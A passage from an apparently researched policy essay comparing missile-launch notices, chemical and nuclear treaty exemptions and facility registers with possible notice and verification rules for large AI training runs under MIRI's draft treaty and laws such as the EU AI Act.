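Unlike the 1988 agreement, the one between India and Pakistan also restricts where missiles can be tested. Neither country may launch a missile from within 40 kilometres of the border or let one land within 75 kilometres of it. The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles or most submarine launches. It also allows several launches in the same window, which Alberque and colleagues think could deepen fears of a surprise attack under cover of a test.

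Officials on both sides told Alberque that the other side had failed to give notice of some launches. But the most serious recent scare involved a launch that did not require notice. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. India could not have given advance notice of a launch that nobody had planned, and it did not use its hotlines afterwards. It acknowledged the accident at a press conference 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that India fired the missile deliberately.

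The Hague Code has more than 140 members, but of the two most important, the United States was slow to comply and Russia stopped. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, complaining that the United States was not doing the same. The United States had been waiting for the two countries' planned joint arrangements. In May 2010 it told other members that it would announce its civilian space launches and "the majority of" its ICBM and SLBM launches, according to an Associated Press report in The Moscow Times. It did not make clear which launches it would leave out. Members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well either country has complied since.

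China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan remain outside the Code (Eurasia Review, *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*, 2026). When China fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific on 6 July 2026, it told Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea only several hours before. On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such tests, including the missile's class and planned trajectory (Gokce, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*, 2026).

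China replied that it had never joined the Code and that its notice was a gesture of goodwill. *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called the criticism politically motivated. Both sides had a point, because a few hours is not long for a small country to clear ships and aircraft from the area, and China had never accepted the standard its critics were applying. The United States and Russia have less to argue about, because they agreed in 1988 exactly how much notice each must give the other.

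### How much the notices have helped

Nobody can count the false alarms that launch notices have prevented, because when a radar operator recognises an expected test, there is no record of what the operator would have thought without the notice. The evidence that notices help is therefore indirect.

Washington and Moscow apparently kept exchanging launch notices through the war in Ukraine and the collapse of their other nuclear agreements, so both governments presumably think the notices are worth having. But sending them takes almost no effort, so even a small benefit could explain why the exchange continued. The Norwegian case is more direct evidence that notices help, because the radar crews had no warning and Russian officers did misread the launch. It is only one case, though, and a notice that reached the crews might not have reassured all of them.

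The United States and the Soviet Union tested ICBMs for about thirty years before 1988, often without any duty to announce the launches, and no test started a war. The danger from any single launch was probably very small, so it is hard to detect whether notices reduced it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each unannounced launch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a nuclear crisis and that notices cut this to 1 in 100,000. Over 1,000 launches, the chance of no crisis would rise from about 90% to 99%. There would probably be no crisis in either case, even though notices had cut the risk by nine-tenths.

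## What notice of a large training run would contain

A rival cannot check notice of a training run by watching the data centre, whereas Moscow can check notice of an American missile test by watching the launch. The data centre would look the same from outside if the operator trained a second, unannounced model alongside the first, or kept training for twice as long as planned.

Training runs also change over the weeks or months they take. Engineers restart a run from a saved copy after a hardware failure, replace part of the data, or continue past the planned end because the model is still improving. A notice that was accurate when filed can therefore become wrong without anyone having lied, so an agreement would have to specify which changes require a new notice.

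The notice would also have to define what counts as one training run. Companies usually train a model on a very large body of data first (pre-training) and then refine it in several further stages (post-training). A government might announce only the pre-training because it considers the later stages routine, and a rival that detected those stages might mistake them for the training of a second, secret model.

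### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. It has published two illustrative versions of a treaty to prevent anyone from building such AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI describes the numbers in this draft as guesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a longer paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

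The two versions sort training runs by size in the same way, but they treat the middle band differently:

| Total computation | Web draft | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report | No report |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report before the start, and the agency may refuse | Report before the start, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

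Both also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. They count any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, however the developer describes it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the 10^24 FLOP threshold, and developers had openly released many of them. MIRI thinks it is too late to stop people from using those models but still possible to stop people from making large modifications to them.

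The ban would cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. MIRI set the limit lower because better algorithms would get more capability out of the same computation. It chose the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP with hobbyists in mind. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach it, so few people would cross it by accident.

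### One run under the web draft

Suppose a company wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100-equivalents. If each sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the run will take about two weeks.

Article IV of the web draft requires the company's government to report the run to a new International Superintelligence Agency before it begins. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The government must also give the agency's staff supervised access to the data, with a log of who looked at what and protections against copying. The agency can ask for any other documents, and it may refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access.

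The agency then has 30 days to reply, and if it does not, the company may start training. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, although the government may appeal to the agency's director or its Executive Council against excessive delay. The wait could easily be longer than the training run.

Before training starts, the agency also approves a set of small changes that the engineers may make without stopping the run, provided they report each one. This partly allows for the way runs change during training, but the draft doesn't define "small". If the engineers wanted to double the amount of data halfway through, they would presumably have to ask again.

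Once training starts, the agency may monitor it and request checkpoints, saved copies of the model at different stages, including the finished one. If the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The order can cover a whole class of runs, so the translation company might have to stop because of something inspectors found in another country.

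MIRI's commentary on the web draft describes runs between 10^22 and 10^24 as needing "reporting but not approval", which is hard to reconcile with the article. The article allows the agency to refuse a run and counts 30 days of silence as approval, and neither rule would make sense if the company didn't need approval. A company that started training the day after filing its report would comply with the commentary but break the article. Negotiators would need to settle this, because a rival looking for a violation would quote whichever text supported its accusation.

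Another difficulty is speed. At a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same translation run would take about three and a half hours, and an operator who continued would reach the 10^24 ban threshold after about seven. An agency that asked for a checkpoint the next morning would be too late to stop a violation. Monitoring can work at such a site only if somebody watches while the chips run and can have them switched off.

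### Approval by a rival's inspectors

Under the paper's proposal, inspectors representing the United States and China must be physically present at the training facility. The run cannot begin until both have approved it in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes.

The report must include all the training data and code, though inspectors can examine both at the facility and may not take away data or storage devices. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list maintained by an international technical body. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still requires inspectors from both countries to approve each run.

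The government uses this notice both to announce the run and to ask permission for it, so the signed form also serves as a licence. The written approval would be useful in a later dispute. If an American inspector had read the code and signed the form, the United States could hardly claim that a Chinese run was secret, though it could still claim that the operator had departed from the plan afterwards.

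But a government acting in bad faith would no longer need to accuse anyone or produce evidence of a violation to hold up a lawful run. It could refuse to sign or ask for repeated modifications. The paper sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not require them to give reasons. Each rival would also have officials reading the other's training code. The approved list might make that less damaging, since the code could contain only techniques the technical body already knew about, but how a company combines known techniques can be valuable too.

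Many proposed AI agreements include some form of licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four include approval by an authority before training, and five include reports on how operators use their computing power. MIRI's proposal includes both.

### A notice without a licence

A much simpler notice would give only the date, site, size and purpose of a run. Scher and colleagues include something close to it in an appendix, which sets out hypothetical stages by which governments might work up to the full treaty. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and model releases above agreed thresholds. They would also exchange confidential annual reports on the purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations of their most consequential systems, leaving out algorithms and the models themselves.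 This stage is meant to reduce the risk that one side mistakes rapid AI progress for a sign of imminent aggression.

Suppose an agreement capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP and required notice of any run above 10^25 FLOP. A government might then give notice that a named data centre will use 20,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days from 1 March to train a general-purpose language model, with an expected total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

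The recipient can check these figures against each other. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 20,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, which matches the announced total. If the site were still at full load at the end of May, it could have reached about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be lawful, but the rival could ask why it was three times what the government had announced. If satellite pictures showed a building large enough for 200,000 chips, the site could have passed the ceiling in about 15 days, and the rival would want to know what the other chips were doing.

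The purpose of a training run is much harder to check, because the same general-purpose language model can write advertisements or help plan a cyberattack. The purpose might still be worth including in the notice, because a whistleblower could later expose a lie.

The three versions differ in what they tell the recipient:

| | Minimal notice | Web draft | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date and site | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
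| Estimated size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Training code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Supervised access | Supervised access |
| Earliest start | On the announced date | On approval, or after 30 days' silence | On written approval by both inspectors |

MIRI's two versions leave out the training run's date, site and purpose, which would help most to explain satellite images, because they are meant for inspectors who will read the code. Those inspectors would soon learn the date and site anyway, and the agency could ask for the purpose. A rival without inspectors would be more reassured by the date and site than by a FLOP estimate that it could not connect to any building.

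A minimal notice would also need a rule for changes. The 1988 agreement allows a launch to slip by a few days before the launching country must send a new notice. A similar rule for training might require an amended notice when a run will finish more than a week late or exceed its declared size by more than 25%. The size margin should allow for honest errors in FLOP estimates, but a 25% margin would also let an operator make every run that much larger than declared without telling anyone.

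A government that planned to break the ceiling could also file a minimal notice, since nobody can check it. But the notice reveals few secrets, so governments might agree to it years before they would let a rival's inspectors read their companies' code.

### Who receives the notice and who may speak about it

A government files a notice partly so that it can cite the notice later if a rival accuses it of cheating. The web draft makes this difficult because it forbids the agency to share information about a declared run unless the agency decides that the run violates the treaty. In that case, the agency must give all the parties enough information to judge for themselves.

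The rule protects the company, whose code and data the agency's staff have seen. But suppose another government publicly claims that the translation model is really a banned military system. The article prevents the agency from saying that it has the notice on file and that its staff have read the code. If it finds no violation, it must stay silent, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has cleared the run or is still checking.

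An accused government could publish its own notice, since the confidentiality rule binds only the agency. But other governments would have to take its word that it filed the notice before the accusation. To solve this, the agency could issue a signed and dated receipt for each notice, which the government would be free to publish. The agency could then confirm that the receipt was genuine without discussing the training run.

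A government could also prove the date itself with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document and that changes if anyone alters the text. The government would publish the hash on the day it filed the notice and keep the notice secret. If it later had to release the notice, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the text was the same. With either a receipt or a hash, an accuser could no longer claim that the government had invented the notice afterwards, though neither would show that the notice was true.

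In the paper, the technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China, so that each can check the other independently. If the United States accused China over a run that China had declared, both governments would know about the declaration, but other countries might not. The paper lets the technical body publish details of its tests on finished models if its Director-General believes this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but it doesn't give the body a similar power to publish details that would clear a government of a false charge.

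A confidential message to the rival may be enough to prevent honest mistakes, but a government that expects the rival to use an accusation as a pretext needs to send the notice to someone whom third countries trust and who is allowed to speak about it.

### What governments can learn from their own companies

Private companies do much of the world's large-scale training, so governments could send accurate notices only if domestic law required those companies to report their plans.

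The clearest such law in force is the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 52*, a company must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", which is 10^25 FLOP. The company must do so without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will.

The second of these triggers can lead to a notice before training has finished. The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*) points out that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate computing power beforehand. A company that has reserved enough chips for a very large run may therefore know before it starts that it will pass the threshold. Its notice must include an estimate of the computation and explain how the company arrived at it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign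 code of practice*. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) have an annex on training computation. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A foreign government can learn from the list that a model exists and is probably very large, but the article does not require the list to include the date or place of training.

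The European Commission's AI Office can now demand more information from companies. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risk fines. A government with similar powers could check a company's figures before passing them to a rival government.

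President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to requiring advance notice, because it covered planned as well as current training. It required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules for advanced models and computing clusters, and MIRI's Technical Governance Team was among those that commented. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rules were final.

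California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. It does not require them to announce a training run in advance, and its reports go to state officials, who do not conduct foreign policy.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply when a company offers a service to the public. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator. Officials can also ask about the training data. The rules have no FLOP threshold, and they do not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. The Chinese government may know more through informal contact with its leading companies, but a rival would find it hard to judge how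 much.

| Rule | What triggers it | When officials find out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of the company knowing |
| US order, 2023–2025 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biological data) | Before or during training |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Around release, or after an incident |
| China's 2023 rules | A public service that could influence opinion | Around launch |

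No FLOP threshold still in force is low enough to cover the training runs that MIRI's treaty allows. The treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and the European threshold is ten times higher. To report runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards, as the treaty requires, governments would need new laws covering many smaller companies and universities, most of which have never had to report their training.

They would also need earlier deadlines. If a company took the full two weeks to tell its government, and the government then waited 30 days for the agency, the company would have to settle its plans at least 44 days before training began.

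### Splitting a run to stay below the threshold

Any threshold gives developers a reason to split a training run that would require notice into smaller runs that fall below it.

MIRI's web draft requires countries to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, and it forbids them to break up or reassign chips to avoid that duty. Its training article has no similar rule. The article limits "any training run" without specifying whether several runs on the same model count together. The EU's threshold, by contrast, applies to the cumulative computation used to train a model.

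Rahman calculates that a determined developer could exceed the limits in MIRI's draft and in the European and Californian laws by splitting a training run across separate locations, with no single cluster large enough to require registration. To counter this, Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers.

Governments have already argued over this kind of splitting in military exercises. The Vienna Document, a set of rules on military openness among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, requires 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops. If at least 13,000 take part, the host must also invite observers from the other members.

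Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad in September 2017, just below the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers. Western officials thought the true figure was far higher. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, said beforehand that more than 100,000 troops would take part. Russia rejected such estimates.

Part of the dispute was over whether to count other exercises that Russia held at around the same time. Western analysts tended to regard them as parts of Zapad, while Moscow regarded them as separate events. Under the Vienna Document, the threshold applies to troops who take part in the same activity under a single operational command. A government can therefore argue that every part of a large exercise is below the threshold if it gives each part its own name and commander.

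Russia may have divided the exercise to keep observers out, and some Western estimates may have included troops who had little to do with it. Observers with full access could have helped to establish how many troops took part, but Russia didn't have to admit them at the troop number it had declared. Belarus did invite some observers from nearby countries. Russian troops left Belarus after the exercise, despite fears that they would stay, but their departure didn't show how many had taken part.

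The declaration increased suspicion because 12,700 was so close to the threshold. An AI agency could look for the same pattern in declared training runs. If a country's runs clustered just below the 10^24 ban, inspectors would have reason to ask whether some of them were parts of one larger run. They could not do this at the 10^22 reporting threshold, because countries would not have to declare runs just below it.

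The treaty could reduce the problem by defining in advance which runs count as one. It might add together all the training that a model and its direct successors receive in a year. Training would then count towards the same total even if the developer paused between stages or moved to another data centre. The developer could still call the next stage a new model, much as Russia could give an exercise a new name, so inspectors would need to check whether training had started from a saved copy of the earlier model.

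Alternatively, each declared data centre could report its total training computation every month, without dividing it into runs. Fifty runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each too small to need its own notice, would appear as a total of 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. But many innocent operators would also report large totals. A university that ran fifty unrelated experiments of that size would report the same total as a developer that had split one large run into fifty, and a suspicious rival would have to find out which had happened.

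## Agreeing beforehand which activities are innocent

A university that runs fifty small experiments would be easier to defend if the treaty parties had already agreed that such experiments are lawful. A suspicious rival could still ask whether the experiments were really small and unrelated, but it could not object to small, unrelated experiments themselves.

To create a permitted category like this, negotiators have to define the activity and choose a test for whether a particular case belongs. They also have to decide whether states must report cases that pass, and how to change the category if it works badly. The negotiators of two older treaties had trouble with several of these steps.

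### Mine blasts under the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions. It still allows mining companies to use conventional explosives, but a very large blast can shake the ground much as a small nuclear test would.

Under the treaty's protocol, which is on the website of the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the monitoring system, states should therefore give notice of any chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more that is set off as a single blast. They should do so in advance if possible, giving the location, time, purpose and layout of the blast and the quantity and type of explosive. They should also send yearly updates about their other large blasts, and may invite foreign visitors to the sites.

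These measures are all voluntary. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) lists them as one part of the verification system, alongside the monitoring stations and on-site inspections. The United States wanted mandatory notices, but many other states feared the burden and doubted that the notices would be useful, according to the US government's analysis of the treaty in FAS's *Confidence-Building Measures*. Canada has written a law that would require anyone who carries out such a blast to report it, but that provision is not in force, according to Justice Canada.

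The definition also leaves a gap. Miners often fire their charges in a rapid sequence, called ripple firing. The United States understood the text to require individual notices only when 300 tonnes explode simultaneously, with ripple-fired blasts of the same total size reported in the yearly update. This spares mines much paperwork, but a foreign seismologist puzzled by a large ripple-fired blast would find no individual notice explaining it.

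Inspectors have a good test for telling a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, because only a nuclear explosion produces radioactive debris. During an on-site inspection they may measure radioactivity, analyse soil and gas samples, and search for underground cavities. The host country may supply its own data and its explanation of the event, which the inspectors must include in their report. A mine operator that gave no notice of a blast can therefore still clear itself afterwards.

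### What the Chemical Weapons Convention allows

Innocent uses are harder to define for chemicals, because the same chemical can be a weapon or a medicine. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention (text on the legal database PacLII), a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the convention does not prohibit and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes in India's implementing act (text on the legal website Indian Kanoon) include industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical "or other peaceful purposes", as well as protection against chemical weapons.

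Inspectors can measure how much material an owner has, even though they cannot see what the owner intends to do with it. A laboratory that claims to need a nerve agent for research is easier to believe if it has two grams than if it has two hundred kilograms.

The duty to report depends on how dangerous the chemical is, and the rules are strictest for Schedule 1, a list that includes nerve agents. According to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to declare it. The exemption does not cover protective work, such as testing gas masks, perhaps because that is closest to military use. Because the 100-gram limit applies to each laboratory separately, a hundred laboratories could each make 99 grams a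 year, almost ten kilograms in total, without declaring any of it. That amount would still count towards the country's one-tonne limit.

For less dangerous chemicals, members had to decide when a mixture contains too little to need declaring. OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000), a decision by members of the organisation that administers the convention, exempts mixtures with 30% or less of most of these chemicals. But members could not yet agree on a limit for a more toxic group, Schedule 2A. They asked scientific advisers for a report and hoped to decide in 2001.

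The advisers reported in February 2001, and members settled the question in December 2009. Under OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009), a mixture with 1% or less of a Schedule 2A chemical needs no declaration. A mixture with up to 10% is also exempt if the plant handles less than a set amount each year. In July 2025, the OPCW was still using its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) to ask members whether they had put these rules into national law.

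As long as national rules differ, one country may declare a factory while another leaves out a factory that does identical work. A rival comparing the declarations could take the difference for concealment. An AI agreement would have the same problem if, for example, one government counted fine-tuning (small adjustments to a finished model) as training and another did not.

### The saxitoxin repair

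Saxitoxin is a poison that collects in shellfish during blooms of toxic algae and can kill people who eat the shellfish. In 1998 more than 30 countries tested shellfish for this kind of poisoning. The only internationally accepted test used mice, and laboratories needed small amounts of pure saxitoxin to calibrate it. One supplier shipped the toxin in units of 360 micrograms.

Saxitoxin is also on Schedule 1, so the sending and receiving governments both had to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any of it moved between countries, even for a food safety laboratory. According to the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998), deliveries that had once taken days could now take six or eight weeks. Nobody could predict red tides, and a laboratory that ran short during one could not safely wait that long.

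Scientists at the seminar signed a statement saying that the 30-day period put human lives at risk. They suggested that transfers of less than 5 milligrams, or about 13 of the supplier's units, would meet urgent needs. Under a change that took effect on 31 October 1999, governments can notify the OPCW of transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes as late as the time of the transfer.

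Members removed the waiting period but kept the notice requirement. This was sensible, because the delay had caused the harm and the OPCW still received a record of every shipment. However, the scientists had also asked for help with urgent research, and the new rule mentions only medical and diagnostic purposes.

Governments then had to change their own laws. OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) names Finland as the first to report doing so. Some national rules still require a short wait. The United States asks importers for three days' notice of these small shipments instead of the usual 45, according to BIS's *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals*. Singapore asks for five days instead of 45, according to Singapore Customs' *Advanced Notification on Transfer of Schedule 1 Chemicals*. The British guidance *Schedule 1 licensing regime exemptions*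 covers research related to shellfish testing only if the laboratory holds quantities consistent with that use.

### Exemptions in MIRI's draft treaty

A hospital that needed to retrain a diagnostic model during an epidemic could face a similar delay under MIRI's web draft, which gives the international agency 30 days to review a medium-sized training run. To avoid such delays, the draft, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, says the agency may exempt specific activities if two-thirds of its Executive Council vote for it and the Director-General judges that the activity is done safely. The draft gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples.

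An exemption can either allow a run above the draft's ban threshold, with the agency overseeing it, or create a presumption that the agency will approve a run in the middle band. The hospital would probably need only the presumption.

The draft lists fields of activity but gives no test for whether an activity belongs to one. Self-driving vehicles are probably the easiest case, because inspectors could check that a model learns from road footage and produces steering commands. "Medical technology" could mean a small model that finds tumours in scans or a very large general-purpose model trained partly on medical literature. Safety evaluations are harder still, because testing a finished model is mostly inference, but evaluators may also train it further to find out whether someone could teach it dangerous skills.

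The voting rule could cause trouble too, because six members of a council of fifteen could block an exemption that a rival's car industry needed, without making any accusation. The article also has no procedure for withdrawing an exemption that turns out to be a mistake.

### Dividing a company's computing by purpose

Governments could ask companies how much of their computing they use for each kind of work, rather than exempting particular projects. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research and development, safety research, and inference for outside customers. Independent auditors would check the figures, ideally with government support.

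The proposal concerns companies and does not depend on a treaty. Lifland presents it as a first step towards delaying the most capable systems, for instance by capping AI research at 10% of a company's computing power. He prefers capping research to only delaying training runs. He argues that if researchers kept improving their methods during a delay, progress could come in a sudden burst once the runs went ahead, and rivals could steal the methods in the meantime.

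A company could cheat by persuading the auditors that forbidden work belongs in another category, or by doing that work on chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development is open to both kinds of cheating and therefore needs audits of this sort. He says he has medium confidence in his arguments.

At a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of a month's work is about 10^24 FLOP, enough for the largest training run MIRI's draft allows. A company could hide such a run by moving one percentage point from its reported research share to its customer service share. Auditors would need very accurate figures to rule out a secret run, but much rougher figures could show whether a company had cut its research from 40% to 10%.

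The line between safety research and other research is also uncertain. Safety was part of the reason researchers developed some methods of training models to follow instructions, but the same methods made chatbots much more useful to customers, so two honest auditors could classify that work differently.

### Telling training from inference

Both MIRI's treaty and Lifland's audits need a way to tell training from inference. Scher and colleagues describe this distinction as the starting point for monitoring chips.

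One method uses the traffic between chips to distinguish training a model from running it for customers. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. When thousands of chips share this work, they have to combine their adjustments frequently. Chips used to answer customers' questions only need to receive text and send text back.

Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything else. If a model has 100 billion parameters and the adjustment to each takes two bytes, one full exchange would be 200 gigabytes. A link that carries one megabyte a second can carry a lot of text, but it would need more than two days for that exchange. A large training run needs many thousands of exchanges. Inspectors would need physical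 access to the chips but would not have to read any code.

The method has limits. Customers who want video need a faster link, and engineers keep finding ways to train with fewer exchanges. A single group of 128 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, could also reach 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's ceiling for post-training, in about 23 days.

Power use is another clue, because chips that train together tend to draw power in step, while the load from inference rises and falls with customer demand. An operator could disguise the pattern with pointless calculations, though inspectors with temporary access to the code could first record the power patterns of work they had identified.

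The most direct check is for inspectors to re-run some of the work listed in the operator's register, using a data centre that both sides trust. If 1% of the entries are false and the inspectors re-run 300 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. They must also show that the chips had too little time left over for a violation. In the example of 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time that month to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP.

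Building a data centre that two rivals trust would be difficult. Baker and colleagues also consider it an unsolved problem to detect code and data that an operator has designed to fool a partial re-run. Even a successful re-run confirms only what the chips computed, which may not show whether the work was innocent.

### Training that generates its own data

Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of post-training, combines training and inference. The model attempts many tasks, such as maths problems or programming exercises. A program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, much like answering customers' questions, and it can take most of the computation.

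Suppose a run uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP, 80% of it to produce attempts. If an agreement counts all of it, the run is four times MIRI's limit for post-training. If only the adjustments count, the run uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP and is lawful. Two governments could therefore examine the same accurate logs and disagree about whether the run violated the agreement.

Limits on traffic are less effective here too. The attempts are mostly text, so many isolated groups of chips could produce them and send them over slow links to one group that adjusts the model. A group of 128 chips could make all the adjustments in this example in about 18 days. Sending the updated model back would take more than two days, but the other groups could work from a slightly outdated copy until it arrived.

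Even ordinary use by customers can become part of training, because a developer may save the conversations and train a new model on them months later. An inspector could not have known this would happen while the chips were producing the text, and the developer might not have known either.

Negotiators could deal with this by classifying inference according to how its output is used. If the output went into a training run, the computation that produced it would count towards the size of that run. Inspectors who re-ran the adjustments would need the training data anyway, so they could compare it with the logs from the chips that had supposedly only served customers. This comparison would require far more access than a slow link provides, and companies would worry about their customers' privacy.

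### Labels as cover

A government planning a forbidden training run would look for the permitted category with the least inspection. It could add medical journals to the training data of a general-purpose model and apply for the medical exemption. Inspectors could apply the chemical convention's test of type and quantity by asking whether a diagnostic tool needs that much computation, or why a tenth of its training data is software code. They could also test the finished model on tasks unrelated to medicine.

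Serving customers may be the best cover for a violation, because it includes so much lawful work. Lifland warns that a company could use a model it offers to the public to do AI research, then bring the results in-house. It could also rent another company's model to do this. The chips would be running inference for a customer, so even a perfect test for distinguishing inference from training would not catch it. Auditors would have to find out who the customer was and what the customer had asked for.

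Mine blasts carry the same risk. A state could try to hide a small nuclear test by setting it off at the same moment as a large chemical explosion it had announced. Other states would then attribute the tremor to the announced blast and be less likely to ask for an inspection.

### Activities outside a narrow category

Strict definitions of permitted activities make forbidden work harder to disguise, but they also exclude more innocent work. In MIRI's paper, a training method too new to be on the approved list would count as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. That inference may often be correct, but an engineer at a translation company could also happen to find a better way to sort training data, and her employer would then have to explain where the idea came from. AI chips can also run weather models and physics simulations, which are neither training nor inference in the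 usual sense. Baker and colleagues treat verifying such work as a separate problem.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 large computing jobs violate the treaty. A narrow category of activities agreed to be innocent would cover half of the lawful jobs and be hard to abuse. A broad category would cover nearly all of the lawful jobs, but it would also let more violators disguise their jobs as innocent.

| | Narrow category | Broad category |
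|---|---|---|
| Lawful jobs inside | 500 | 960 |
| Violations inside | 1 | 5 |
| Lawful jobs outside | 490 | 30 |
| Violations outside | 9 | 5 |
| Chance that an outside job is a violation | 1.8% | 14% |

Falling outside the narrow category is weak evidence of guilt, because almost half of the lawful jobs fall outside it too. A fair-minded rival would not be alarmed by a 1.8% chance that such a job is a violation. But a government looking for a pretext could pick any of those 490 jobs and say truthfully that it was not on the list of permitted activities. The broad category protects most of these operators, but it also lets half of the violators pass as lawful.

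The Chemical Weapons Convention includes "other peaceful purposes" among the purposes it permits, so a chemist who invents a harmless new use does not have to wait for members to add it to a list. An AI agreement could do the same for small training runs, as MIRI's drafts do below 10^22 FLOP. The phrase would be too loose for large general-purpose models, because almost any developer could claim a peaceful purpose and the amount of computation used would seldom disprove it.

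Categories defined by size also become more permissive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The saxitoxin change came two and a half years after the chemical convention entered into force. If the estimate holds for that long, an exemption for medical models up to a fixed size would end up allowing models as capable as those that had once needed about 16 times as much computation. The council would have to tighten it, against the wishes of companies that had built products around it. An exemption could instead expire every year unless the council renewed it, but hospitals and carmakers would then have to plan for the possibility that it would lapse.

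## Lists of chemical plants, nuclear sites and data centres

Inspectors need a list of facilities because they can't decide whether an exemption covers a training run without knowing where the run is taking place. Governments have kept registers of chemical plants since 1997, and India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites since 1992.

### An ink factory under the Chemical Weapons Convention

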